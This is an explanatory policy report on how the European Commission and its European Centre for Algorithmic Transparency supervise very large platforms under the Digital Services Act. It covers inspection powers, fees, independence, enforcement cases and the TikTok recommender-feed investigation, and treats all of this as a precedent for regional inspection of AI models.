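# The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Digital Services Act audits as a precedent for regional inspection of AI models and compute

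## What the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission see inside a platform

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the European Union's law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. National regulators enforce much of it, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises compliance with the extra duties that apply to the very largest services. The Commission has done this since 2023 using its own technical staff, legal powers to demand data, and yearly audits that the companies must arrange and pay for.

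A regional body that inspects AI models and the computing power used to train them would need at least a rule for deciding whom to inspect, a legal right to obtain evidence, people able to understand it, and penalties that make refusing worse than complying. The EU has tried some version of all four on platforms, but the DSA has no rules on computing power.

### Which services the Commission supervises

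Under Article 33, the extra duties apply to any online platform or search engine that has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has formally designated it. Companies must publish their user numbers every six months, and the Commission can use those numbers to designate a service. If a company does not report them, the Commission can rely on other information after giving the company ten working days to comment. The duties start four months after the company is notified. If a service then stays below the threshold for a full year, the Commission must lift the designation, as it did for the pornography site Stripchat in 2025.

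The European Parliament and Council justified regional supervision in the law's preamble on the grounds that a failure at a service of this reach can harm people in many countries and may be "particularly complex to identify and address". The European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* (very large online platforms and search engines) suggests a further argument. Of the 28 services on it in November 2026, 17 come under the Irish national regulator, so leaving supervision to national authorities would have given most of the work to one small country.

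The Commission's most recent designations, made on 31 August 2026, are Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, which have until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT, with a reported 159.1 million EU users, is the first AI chatbot under the DSA, as Schumacher reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026). The Commission classed it as a search engine. Designation applies to the service people use. A separate law, the AI Act, covers the underlying model and gives the Commission's AI Office its own power to evaluate models.

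A user count is a crude test, and companies have disputed it. Zalando, the German fashion retailer, reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business but only 26.8 million for third-party content, so the result depends heavily on which users are counted. It lost its challenge in the EU's General Court in September 2025. *Digital Services Act*, a running summary by a law professor (Peers, 2026), reports that Amazon also lost and that both companies have appealed. Stripchat lost in October 2026, and three other pornography sites are still waiting for judgment.

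### The duty to find and reduce systemic risks

Designated platforms have to look for trouble themselves before anyone inspects them. Under Article 34 they must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design, functioning or use of their service. They must do this at least once a year, and also before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Systemic risk here means a society-wide harm, and the law lists four groups:

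- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic debate, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The assessment must cover the platform's recommender systems (the software that chooses and ranks what a user sees), content moderation, advertising and data practices. Companies must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request, so investigators have existing records to start from.

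Article 35 also requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. The law lists examples, such as testing and adapting a recommender system or adding age checks, but leaves much of the choice to the platform.

Critics object that the DSA gives an open-ended list of systemic risks instead of defining the term. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) review this complaint in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, noting that the list gives flexibility but leaves the meaning open to political pressure and to bargaining with platforms. They still prefer the DSA to the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, when its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. They think such a threshold may overlook smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure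 while catching large models that society barely depends on. Because the DSA is vague, an inspector cannot determine whether a safeguard is "effective" just by reading the code. Someone first has to decide what to measure, and the company will hold much of the data.

On 3 December 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had neither properly assessed nor adequately reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It based this partly on Meta's own annual risk reports. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk remained largely unchanged over the first four. The evidence also included public material, Meta's replies to information requests, and complaints that reached the Commission through the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. Meta can still contest the findings.

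### The stages of an investigation

The Commission may use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings, and nearly every case in its public timeline starts with a request for information. This is a formal demand, under Article 67, for documents, data or explanations. The Commission cannot fine a company for ignoring a "simple" request, but it can fine one that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also impose that fine for failing to reply, and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover for each day of delay. The Commission can also send requests to any other business or professional who may reasonably know something about the suspected breach, including the firms that audit the platform, regardless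 of where they store the information.

Interviews under Article 68 are the weakest of the tools. The Commission may question anyone who agrees to talk and may record the conversation, but it cannot penalize anyone for declining.

On paper, inspection is the Commission's strongest investigative power. Article 69 allows its officials to enter the premises of the platform, or of anyone else to whom they could send an information request. They can copy records, seal rooms and question staff. They can also require access to, and explanations of, the company's IT system, algorithms and data handling, and they may bring outside experts. Unlike in a voluntary interview, the company can be fined for failing to give complete information. If it refuses an inspection that the Commission has ordered by decision, it faces the 1% fine and the daily penalties, and the member state concerned must help the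 Commission, with police if its national law allows. Where that help needs a judge's approval, the judge can check that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary.

The Commission's timeline up to 6 November 2026 lists no inspection of this kind, so as far as the public record shows, the DSA's most intrusive power has never been used. Officials did make an unannounced visit to Temu's Dublin premises from 2 to 5 December 2025, but under a different law, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, as the law firm Houthoff's *New step in FSR enforcement* explains. The DSA power also relies on the police and courts of a member state, whose reach ends at the EU's borders. That limit may matter little when a platform keeps the relevant people and records in Dublin, but it would matter a lot for an AI developer whose engineers and chips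 are on another continent.

Article 72, on monitoring, comes closest to what people usually mean by looking inside an algorithm. The Commission can order a designated platform to give access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. It can also appoint independent experts to help, and require the company to keep documents it might otherwise delete. It issued such a retention order to TikTok in December 2024, in connection with the Romanian elections, and another to X in January 2025. The article does not specify whether "access" means a copy of the code, a supervised session at a terminal or a live connection. A platform that refuses risks the 1% fine. Oddly, these orders are not on the list of measures that daily penalties can enforce, so if a company kept refusing, the Commission would presumably have to repeat its demand as a formal request for information.

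If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings, after which national regulators can no longer pursue the same conduct. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, and the threat of them may be enough to make a platform change its service. In April 2024 the Commission told TikTok that it intended to impose interim measures over features of the TikTok Lite app. TikTok suspended the features within two days and had accepted binding commitments by August.

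Ordinary cases move more slowly. Before it can find a breach, the Commission must send the company preliminary findings, which state provisionally what it thinks is wrong. The company then gets access to the investigation file, except for confidential and internal material, and has at least 14 days to reply. A board of national regulators gives its view. The Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision only after these steps, with a fine of up to 6% of the company's total worldwide annual turnover. If the company has breached duties specific to the largest services, it must also draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit of the corrective measures. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

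By early December 2026 the Commission had gone all the way to a fine three times.

| Platform | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | July 2024 | December 2025 | €120 million |
| Temu | October 2024 | July 2025 | May 2026 | €200 million |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 | July 2026 | €550 million |

That is between 19 and 28 months from opening to fine. An AI developer could well replace its leading model more than once in that time.

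A company can also settle by offering commitments. If the commitments satisfy the Commission, it makes them binding and closes that part of the case, but it can reopen the matter if the company breaks them. On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's commitments on its tools for reporting illegal content and appealing moderation decisions. The preliminary findings dated from October 2025, and Meta now has four months to make the changes, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Three days after accepting the commitments, the Commission issued its provisional findings against Meta on scam advertisements.

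### Outside testing and inside access

All of these powers serve two methods of inspection, outside testing and inside access. Outside testing means examining a system through its inputs and outputs, without seeing its code or internal data, much as an official might buy a loaf of bread and weigh it at home. Inside access means examining the code, internal data or documents, or, for an AI model, the weights (the numbers that training produces). An official who goes into the bakery to read the recipe and check the scales has this kind of access.

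The fine on X drew on both evidence that anyone could gather and evidence available only from inside the company. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) examines the 183-page decision. Commission staff tested X's public archive of advertisements and found that every report, even an empty one, took three minutes and 20 seconds to arrive, because the tool made the user's browser check for updates exactly 100 times at two seconds each. Anyone with a browser could have found this. The Commission also worked out that X's human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application for "verified" status, which outsiders cannot measure.

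The Commission gets technical knowledge from three groups, whose access to information overlaps only in part. The first is its own experts, including those at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), a technical unit in the Commission's in-house science service. They can use any information the Commission obtains through its legal powers, and can compare one company's answers with a competitor's or with information from a national regulator. But they are mostly limited to information that someone thought to request.

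Under Article 37, an outside firm audits the platform's compliance at least once a year, even if no one suspects a breach. The platform must open all relevant data and premises to the auditor, so the auditor can watch ordinary routines that Commission staff would see only during an inspection. The law forbids fees that depend on the result of the audit, but the auditor still has a commercial tie to the platform because the platform chooses and pays the auditor.

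Outside researchers have a narrower right to data, under Article 40, but they can start from what users see. A French institute for the study of complex systems took the advertisements that a sample of French users had seen on X in 2023 and 2024, looked for them in X's archive, and found only 58%. Someone inspecting only the archive could not have noticed that the rest were missing. Researchers who obtain non-public data under Article 40 must also commit to publishing their results free of charge, whereas the Commission presumes that the evidence it collects should stay secret. A committee of the US House of Representatives made the X decision public in January 2026, before the Commission posted it. Confidentiality helps the Commission meet its legal duty to protect trade secrets, but Fabbri suspects that the secrecy owes more to habits from competition cases, because a researcher with no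 confidential material could in principle reproduce most of the findings against X.

The case against X is limited evidence about inside access. The Commission described X's infringements as "self-explanatory". Showing that a recommender system keeps people scrolling against their own interest is harder, and Fabbri expects it to require investigative tools that the Commission did not use on X.

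## The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency: a technical unit inside the regulator

The Commission created ECAT because the right to demand an algorithm is of little use to officials who cannot understand it. The centre opened in Seville on 18 April 2023, about four months before the DSA's extra duties began to bind the first designated platforms. The European Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT)*, a page written while the centre was still being set up, states that the centre's main purpose is to support supervision with in-house and outside expertise. The Commission also hoped that ECAT would bring together researchers and auditors who study platforms.

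### Why ECAT sits in the Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, hosts ECAT, for reasons that seem to have been mostly practical. According to SwissCore's *Big Tech algorithms are now under close observation*, ECAT started out using the JRC's existing budget and premises. Invest in Spain's *Seville Opens European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency Headquarters* links the choice of city to the work of the JRC's Digital Economy Unit, which was already there. Some staff work in Brussels and in Ispra, in northern Italy, under the plan described in the Law Society of Ireland's *European Commission to set up algorithmic transparency unit* (2022). The Commission opened the centre five months after the DSA entered into force, without the separate law that a new EU agency would have required.

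The Commission's department for digital policy (DG CONNECT), not ECAT, runs cases. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), the first of its yearly accounts of DSA costs, describes three enforcement units in DG CONNECT. One supervises the designated platforms, another deals with national regulators and legal consistency, and a third provides technological and economic expertise. So DG CONNECT has its own technical specialists, and its staff also manage ECAT's work for the DSA.

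DG CONNECT decides what to investigate and sends the formal requests. ECAT, which has no legal powers of its own, runs tests and interprets the responses.

### Staff and budget

The Commission does not publish a current headcount for ECAT. Innovation Origins reported during the first recruitment round that ECAT would have 30 experts and had already hired 10. SwissCore reported a planned staff of 30 to 40 by the end of 2023. Vacancies on ECAT's news page have been for data scientists and AI scientists, including an applied data scientist to work on DSA enforcement.

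Much better figures exist for DSA supervision as a whole, in the 2024 cost report and the editions the Commission published in 2025 and 2026.

| Year | Average staff (full-time equivalents) | Cost of supervision | Of which to the JRC or ECAT | Fees charged to platforms for the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from 16 November 2022) | 36 | €26.1 million | €15.0 million | €45.2 million |
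| 2024 | 81 | €45.8 million | €7 million | €58.2 million |
| 2025 | 138 | €42.6 million | €1 million | €54.8 million |

The payments to ECAT are a poor guide to its size, despite their apparent sharp fall. The 2023 figure covers two agreements with the JRC on risk assessment and algorithmic expertise, which may include work outside ECAT. The reports also do not specify how many years each agreement covers or how much the JRC spends on ECAT from its own funds. Still, DG CONNECT clearly buys a lot of expertise elsewhere. In 2025 it paid the EU's intellectual property office €5 million for help with counterfeits and similar risks, five times what it paid ECAT. It spent another €3.5 million on nine outside contracts on subjects such as financial scams and recommender systems.

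ECAT's funding is also hard to follow. The European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation* (2023) forecast the costs that platforms' fees would cover in 2024. It excluded ECAT because other EU programs were provisionally paying for it until 2025. But the accounts for 2024 list €7 million for ECAT among the costs that the fees covered. Non-staff spending that year exceeded the forecast by €7.3 million, and the unplanned payment to ECAT may explain most of the difference.

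Recruitment has been a bigger problem than money. The Commission expected to need 123 full-time equivalents in 2024 but averaged 81. In 2025 it recruited 80 people, but later in the year than planned, and it spent €15.7 million less than forecast. About half of that underspend was on staff. Its target for 2026 was 270 full-time equivalents, nearly double the 2025 average, and the 2026 edition of the *Overview* gives the same target for 2027.

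About two-thirds of the 2025 staff time came from contract agents, who cost the Commission roughly half as much as officials and temporary agents. An inspectorate for AI models would probably find hiring even harder, because it would compete with AI developers for the same people.

### Inspections, research and advice on data access

According to the European Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2026), the centre supports enforcement by inspecting algorithmic systems and testing how they behave, which is the kind of work needed to examine TikTok's recommendation feed. The Commission's spending plans show some of the equipment involved, including unlocked phones, separate secure networks, and software for extracting and monitoring data. In 2025 the Commission also paid for forensic tools and "data rooms". A separate network presumably makes it harder for a platform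 to recognize a regulator's tests and helps keep the evidence intact.

ECAT's research is meant to help the Commission measure systemic risks. Its scientists study the short- and long-term effects of algorithms on society and develop methods for judging whether recommender systems are fair and transparent.

One of the Centre's publications, which scientific officer Arianna Sala presented at a roundtable, is an umbrella review of social media use and adolescents' mental health. An umbrella review compares the conclusions of existing reviews and involves no new experiment. A case team can use it to check whether a concern has support across many studies and to decide which harms to look for. It cannot establish that a particular platform's feed causes those harms, so investigators also need the platform's own data or a test of the service.

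The third part of ECAT's work is advising on how regulators and researchers can get data securely. Its news page highlights a related report on the mechanisms that platforms offer researchers for accessing publicly available data. Such a survey compares what companies make available. It helps identify platforms that offer less than their competitors, but it reveals nothing about data that no company has released.

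In a brochure about ECAT, Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024) describe its scientists as cooperating with industry, academia and civil society to analyze transparency and assess risks. The public can read the centre's research and judge its quality, but the results of its inspections go into case files that the Commission presumes to be confidential. So outsiders have no good way to tell how often an ECAT test has changed the course of a case, which makes it difficult to say how well the centre performs its main job.

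### The supervisory fee

The designated platforms pay for their own supervision. Under Article 43 of the DSA, the Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the companies, mainly by each service's number of monthly users in the EU. No company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual profit (Euronews, 2025). A company with a profit of €1 billion would pay at most €500,000, and one with a loss would pay nothing.

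This arrangement is attractive because the money is reserved for supervision and grows with the workload. If the Commission underspends, it lowers a later fee, so the 2025 surplus cuts the amount due in 2026 to €42.9 million. The sums are also small for most of the companies. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

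The companies object mostly to how the Commission divides the bill. The industry lobby CCIA (2023) opposed a draft rule that would have made some services cover what others did not pay because of the cap. Meta later complained that companies with many users but no profits escape the fee, as PYMNTS's *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (2025) reported. That criticism seems fair, because a platform can lose money for years while it builds an enormous audience, and its losses do not reduce the work of supervising it.

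Meta and TikTok won in court on a narrower point. To count users the same way for every service, the Commission had used estimates from two market-data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and described the method in an annex to each company's fee decision. On 10 September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025) and the parallel Meta case, the court held that the counting method was too important to appear only in an annex. The Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can veto.

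The companies did not get their money back. According to the court's press release, the judges found no error in the obligation to pay, and they kept the annulled decisions in effect so that the Commission could adopt the method properly. It would have up to 12 months after the judgments became final.

The Commission appealed the Meta judgment on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, and appealed the TikTok judgment as well. The judgments are not final while the appeals continue, so the 12 months have not started. The Commission's June 2026 fee estimate still relied on the 2023 rules.

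The number of lawsuits rose from five when the Commission finished its accounts for 2024 to eleven a year later, with Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat among the challengers. Besides the user counts, some of the companies dispute the use of a whole corporate group's profits to calculate the cap, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). Every provider has nevertheless paid. The only late payment in the three rounds was Meta's for 2024, which arrived eight days after the deadline, with interest.

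The dispute has also spread beyond fees. Brandstätter (2026), in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, notes that without a clear method, smaller services cannot be sure whether they have crossed the 45-million-user threshold. A fee on AI developers would also need a measure, perhaps revenue or training compute, and companies would have the same reasons to contest it. A simple precaution would be to write the method into the legislation before charging the first fee.

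### Independence from the Commission

ECAT's scientists advise the European Commission, which investigates companies, decides whether they broke the law and sets the fine. Commissioners, who are political appointees, make the final decision, and the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. Its critics therefore worry that an unrelated political interest may outweigh a technical finding.

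The present arrangement has two advantages. An ECAT scientist who needs a missing dataset can go to the case team, which can demand it under threat of a fine. A separate institute without its own powers would have to persuade another body to make the demand, and the delay could matter in an urgent case. Responsibility is also clear, because the Commission has to defend the evidence in court and cannot blame an outside adviser if it is bad.

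But the arrangement hides disagreement between ECAT and the Commission. Suppose ECAT concluded that a platform's feed was harming children, and the Commission then dropped the case because of a trade negotiation. The company might know about the finding, but the public would probably never hear of it. Outsiders could not distinguish this from a case that the Commission dropped because ECAT found nothing. No public evidence shows that anything like this has happened, but the current secrecy would keep such evidence from the public.

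A separate agency could take two forms. In the weaker form, it would test platforms and publish its own technical findings, while the Commission would still decide what to do about them. This would address most of the concern about suppressed results if the agency had its own right to data.

The stronger version, in which the agency would also find breaches and impose fines, faces a legal obstacle. Under the Court of Justice's 1958 *Meroni* judgment, EU institutions can delegate clearly defined executive powers but not broad policy discretion. The European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, fines credit rating agencies, but under a law that lists the infringements and the range of fines in detail. An agency judging whether a platform's safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" would have far more discretion.

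The Commission could get some of the benefit without a new agency by publishing ECAT's test reports, minus trade secrets, once a case ends, and by giving reasons whenever it closes a case without action. This would do little to resist pressure while a case is open, but officials would know that the technical record would eventually be published.

### The fine on X and pressure from Washington

The best test of the Commission's independence so far is its first DSA fine, which it imposed on X in December 2025, when the US government had been campaigning against the law for months. Il Sole 24 Ore's *From the Digital Services Act ban to the Breton case* describes a diplomatic effort in 2025 to build opposition to the DSA, collect examples of alleged censorship of Americans and push for substantial changes.

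Five days after the fine, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, pointed to language on fair treatment of American digital companies in that summer's trade deal, as Bloomberg's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) reported. At the end of December the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had led enforcement of the DSA. Lawfare considered the bans a likely response to the X decision.

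The Commission asked Washington for an explanation and, in a statement carried by DW, promised to respond "swiftly and decisively" if needed. Breton called the EU institutions' reaction "very weak, too weak", according to Bloomberg's *Former EU Official Hit With US Visa Ban Urges Bloc to Fight* (2025).

Moving enforcement to a separate agency would not have prevented the visa bans. At least two of the five people banned had no say in the X decision. Breton had already left the Commission, and the other ran the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

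In September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's bid to have the General Court annul the fine. It argues that the Commission was trying to extend its authority to American companies that are not present in its jurisdiction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine*. If the court accepted this argument, its ruling would also cast doubt on any European inspection of a foreign AI developer. The Commission told reporters that it was ready to defend its position and had plenty of evidence (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

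The pressure did not stop the Commission from enforcing its rules against American companies. In January 2026, weeks after the visa bans, it opened a new investigation into X's AI chatbot, Grok, and extended its existing one into X's recommender systems. In July it provisionally found that the design of Facebook and Instagram encourages addictive use, and it issued the further provisional findings on scam advertisements in December. It also fined Google €890 million in July under other EU rules, which AFP's *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury* (2026) noted risked worsening relations with Washington. X, the company at the center of the dispute, has made some concessions too. In July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the December decision, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

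Other facts suggest that the Commission has been somewhat cautious. The fine on X was lower than many observers had expected, and Lawfare notes that it concerned the part of the investigation unrelated to content moderation. The Commission had been investigating the politically harder questions, on illegal content and disinformation, since December 2023, and in February 2026 Peers recorded that it had not reached even preliminary findings on them.

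X's case also took 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine, compared with 10 for Temu and 13 for AliExpress. Temu and AliExpress are both Chinese, and both received larger fines than X. As of early December 2026, X was the only American company that had been fined under the DSA.

There are innocent explanations for all of this. The first case under a new law usually takes longer, and it is easier to show that a marketplace sells illegal goods than that a social network has handled disinformation badly. The Commission's activity figures are also inconclusive. It sent fewer requests for information in 2025 (more than 80) than in 2024 (about 100), but it issued seven sets of preliminary findings in 2025. Its counts of formal proceedings do not add up across its yearly reports: ten by the end of 2024 and four more in 2025, but a total of 19. On the whole, the evidence is consistent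 with the Commission continuing to enforce the law but choosing its cases carefully. Some cases against American companies might still have moved faster without the pressure.

The Commission also faces pressure to be tougher. In September 2026, European lawmakers demanded that it force Meta to change the "addictive" design of its platforms, according to AFP's *EU lawmakers demand Brussels force Meta to 'protect' European children* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate was more encouraged, and Sarah K (2026) wrote in its *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* that the EU was putting companies' risk assessments "to the test".

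American politics may have had a clearer effect on those assessments than on the Commission. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, compared the risk reports that large platforms published in late 2025 with the previous year's. Google replaced "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information" in the parts of its report that he reviewed, which covered YouTube. Meta now called freedom of expression its "north star" and gave less prominence to fact-checking, while LinkedIn removed a statement about working through the EU's codes on disinformation and hate speech. TikTok added detail on fact-checking. Bernard warns that the reports are hard to compare because companies keep changing their format and methods, and an omission may only be an edit for length. But these reports are among the first documents that investigators use, so if a company stops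 describing a risk, ECAT or the case team will have to find it themselves.

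## Testing TikTok's recommendation feed, 2024 to 2026

TikTok's "For You" feed is a continuous stream of short videos that the app's recommender system picks for each user. The system learns a lot from how long someone watches each video, so people shape their feeds without meaning to. Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026) reports that 170 million people in the EU use TikTok. The Commission's investigation of the feed is the most detailed public EU examination of an algorithm so far. By early December 2026, the Commission had issued only preliminary findings about the feed, and TikTok rejects them.

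### The cases against TikTok

The Commission opened its main proceedings against TikTok after studying the company's September 2023 risk assessment and its replies to requests for information (European Commission, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). The Commission has since dealt with that investigation in parts and opened two separate ones. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) lists most of the steps and quotes the latest press release at length.

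| Date | Subject | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2024 | Minors, advertising, researchers' data access, addictive design, harmful content | Main proceedings opened |
| 22 April 2024 | TikTok Lite rewards | Separate proceedings, closed with binding commitments on 5 August 2024 |
| December 2024 | Election risks | Separate proceedings opened |
| October 2025 | Researchers' access to public data | Preliminary findings |
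| December 2025 | Advertising transparency | Binding commitments |
| 6 February 2026 | Addictive design | Preliminary findings |
| 24 July 2026 | Minors' accounts | Preliminary findings |
| 6 November 2026 | Repeated exposure to harmful themes ("rabbit holes") | Preliminary findings |

The TikTok Lite case was the first the Commission closed under the DSA, after 105 days. The app, a separate version of TikTok launched in France and Spain, gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. The European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) explains that TikTok had not submitted the risk assessment the DSA requires before such a launch. The Commission could therefore rely on the missing document without measuring how addictive the rewards were. TikTok promised to withdraw the program permanently and not to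 launch another one that would get around the withdrawal.

The election case also concerns the recommender. According to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024), it covers the risk that someone could manipulate recommendations through coordinated or automated activity.

The February 2026 findings cover infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized feed. The Commission provisionally concluded that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also provisionally found the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and the parental controls too demanding for parents. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists the evidence as risk reports, internal data and documents, TikTok's answers,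 scientific research and interviews with experts. TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

The July findings needed less interpretation, because an investigator can check most of them in the app's settings. Minors could make their accounts public, which let people without a TikTok account see their videos, and the feed could recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission asks TikTok to show minors' videos by default only to people the minors have accepted, and to stop recommending those videos in the feed.

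### How the Commission built the November case

In its November findings, the European Commission alleges that TikTok did not properly assess how its recommender could lead people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos on themes such as sadness, isolation or body image, and did not take effective measures against them. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends.

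Most public information about the investigation comes from a press briefing reported by Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. Officials said they had obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analyzed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They had spent two and a half years developing their investigative tools but would not describe specific test methods, because platforms could then game the tests.

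The investigators chose videos that were legal and that TikTok's own rules allow, including the "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" trends. Hundreds of these videos in a row may be harmful, especially to a vulnerable teenager, even if one alone is not. This made the case harder to build, because investigators had to decide which themes become harmful through repetition and then examine whole sequences, rather than count forbidden videos that TikTok had failed to remove.

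The Commission judged three of TikTok's safeguards ineffective. In its view, "dispersion", TikTok's name for breaking up runs of similar videos, does not reduce repetition enough, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. According to the press release that Bot Mutiny quotes, the "not interested" button loses its effect because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

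TikTok had recognized some of these risks in its reports. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines the 2025 edition, which calls the problem "Concentrated Content". The report does not specify how much repetition the dispersion system allows. It rates the risk remaining after safeguards as "Medium", partly based on the number of rule-breaking videos TikTok removed, even though dispersion is meant for videos that break no rules. It also assesses user controls by how many people use them rather than whether they change the feed. If Isola is right, a careful reader of the report could establish much of the first alleged failure without testing the feed.

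The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the Commission had made statements that were "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture" (Chan, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, 2026). The Commission is also investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram (AsiaOne, *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects*, 2026).

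The case is still undecided, but officials told reporters that it had directly inspired part of the proposed KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying only on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

It is not publicly known how much of the testing ECAT did. The Commission credited the Irish regulator with supporting the investigation, but the public accounts of the findings do not describe any work by ECAT. The centre very probably took part, because testing recommender systems is its job and it was already a year old when the tool-building began.

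### How to test a feed from outside

Researchers have published enough tests of TikTok to show how the method works. A typical test has five steps:

1. Create several new accounts with the same country, age and type of device.
2. Give one account a scripted interest. For example, it watches every sad video to the end and skips everything else within two seconds.
3. Run a control account at the same time that skips everything.
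4. Record every video that each account receives, and label its theme with human raters, software or both.
5. Compare how the theme's share of each feed changes, then repeat the whole test with fresh accounts.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Two accounts each receive 200 videos, and the tester counts the sad ones.

| Position in the feed | Sad videos, test account | Sad videos, control account |
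|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 4 | 2 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 1 |
| 101–150 | 19 | 2 |
| 151–200 | 22 | 1 |
| Total | 56 (28%) | 6 (3%) |

Sad videos made up 44% of the last 50 videos in the test account's feed and 2% of the last 50 in the control's, so TikTok was not simply showing everyone more sad videos that week.

The tester then asks whether chance could explain the difference. The usual calculation divides the gap between the two shares by the variation that one would expect if both feeds had the same underlying share, here the combined 62 sad videos out of 400, or 15.5%:

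$$z = \frac{0.28 - 0.03}{\sqrt{0.155 \times 0.845 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 6.9$$

A value above about 2.6 passes the common 99% test. But the formula treats each video as an independent draw, while the feed reacts to every view, so one sad video near the start may lead to many more. This makes the result look more certain than it is, so repeating the test with new pairs of accounts is more useful than having one pair scroll for longer.

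To test a safeguard such as the "not interested" button, the tester can make two copies of the test account. One keeps watching sad videos, while the other marks each of them "not interested". If the next 200 videos include 60 sad ones for the first copy and 12 for the second, the button works while someone is using it. The tester would then have the second copy stop pressing the button to see whether the effect lasts.

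### What academic tests found

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, did almost exactly this with cooking, fitness and sports betting. They ran TikTok's app on simulated Android phones. To copy an account, they recorded the data it sent to TikTok and sent an altered version from a new account, so that TikTok treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos as the original.

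After an account searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results, its next 200 videos included 89 about cooking, 89 about betting or 76 about fitness, depending on the topic. Accounts that skipped every video received 17 cooking videos and three on each of the other topics.

The researchers then tested users' controls over the feed, starting with cooking videos. These made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that began skipping them, and 4.75% for those that pressed "not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in the feed of an account with no history.

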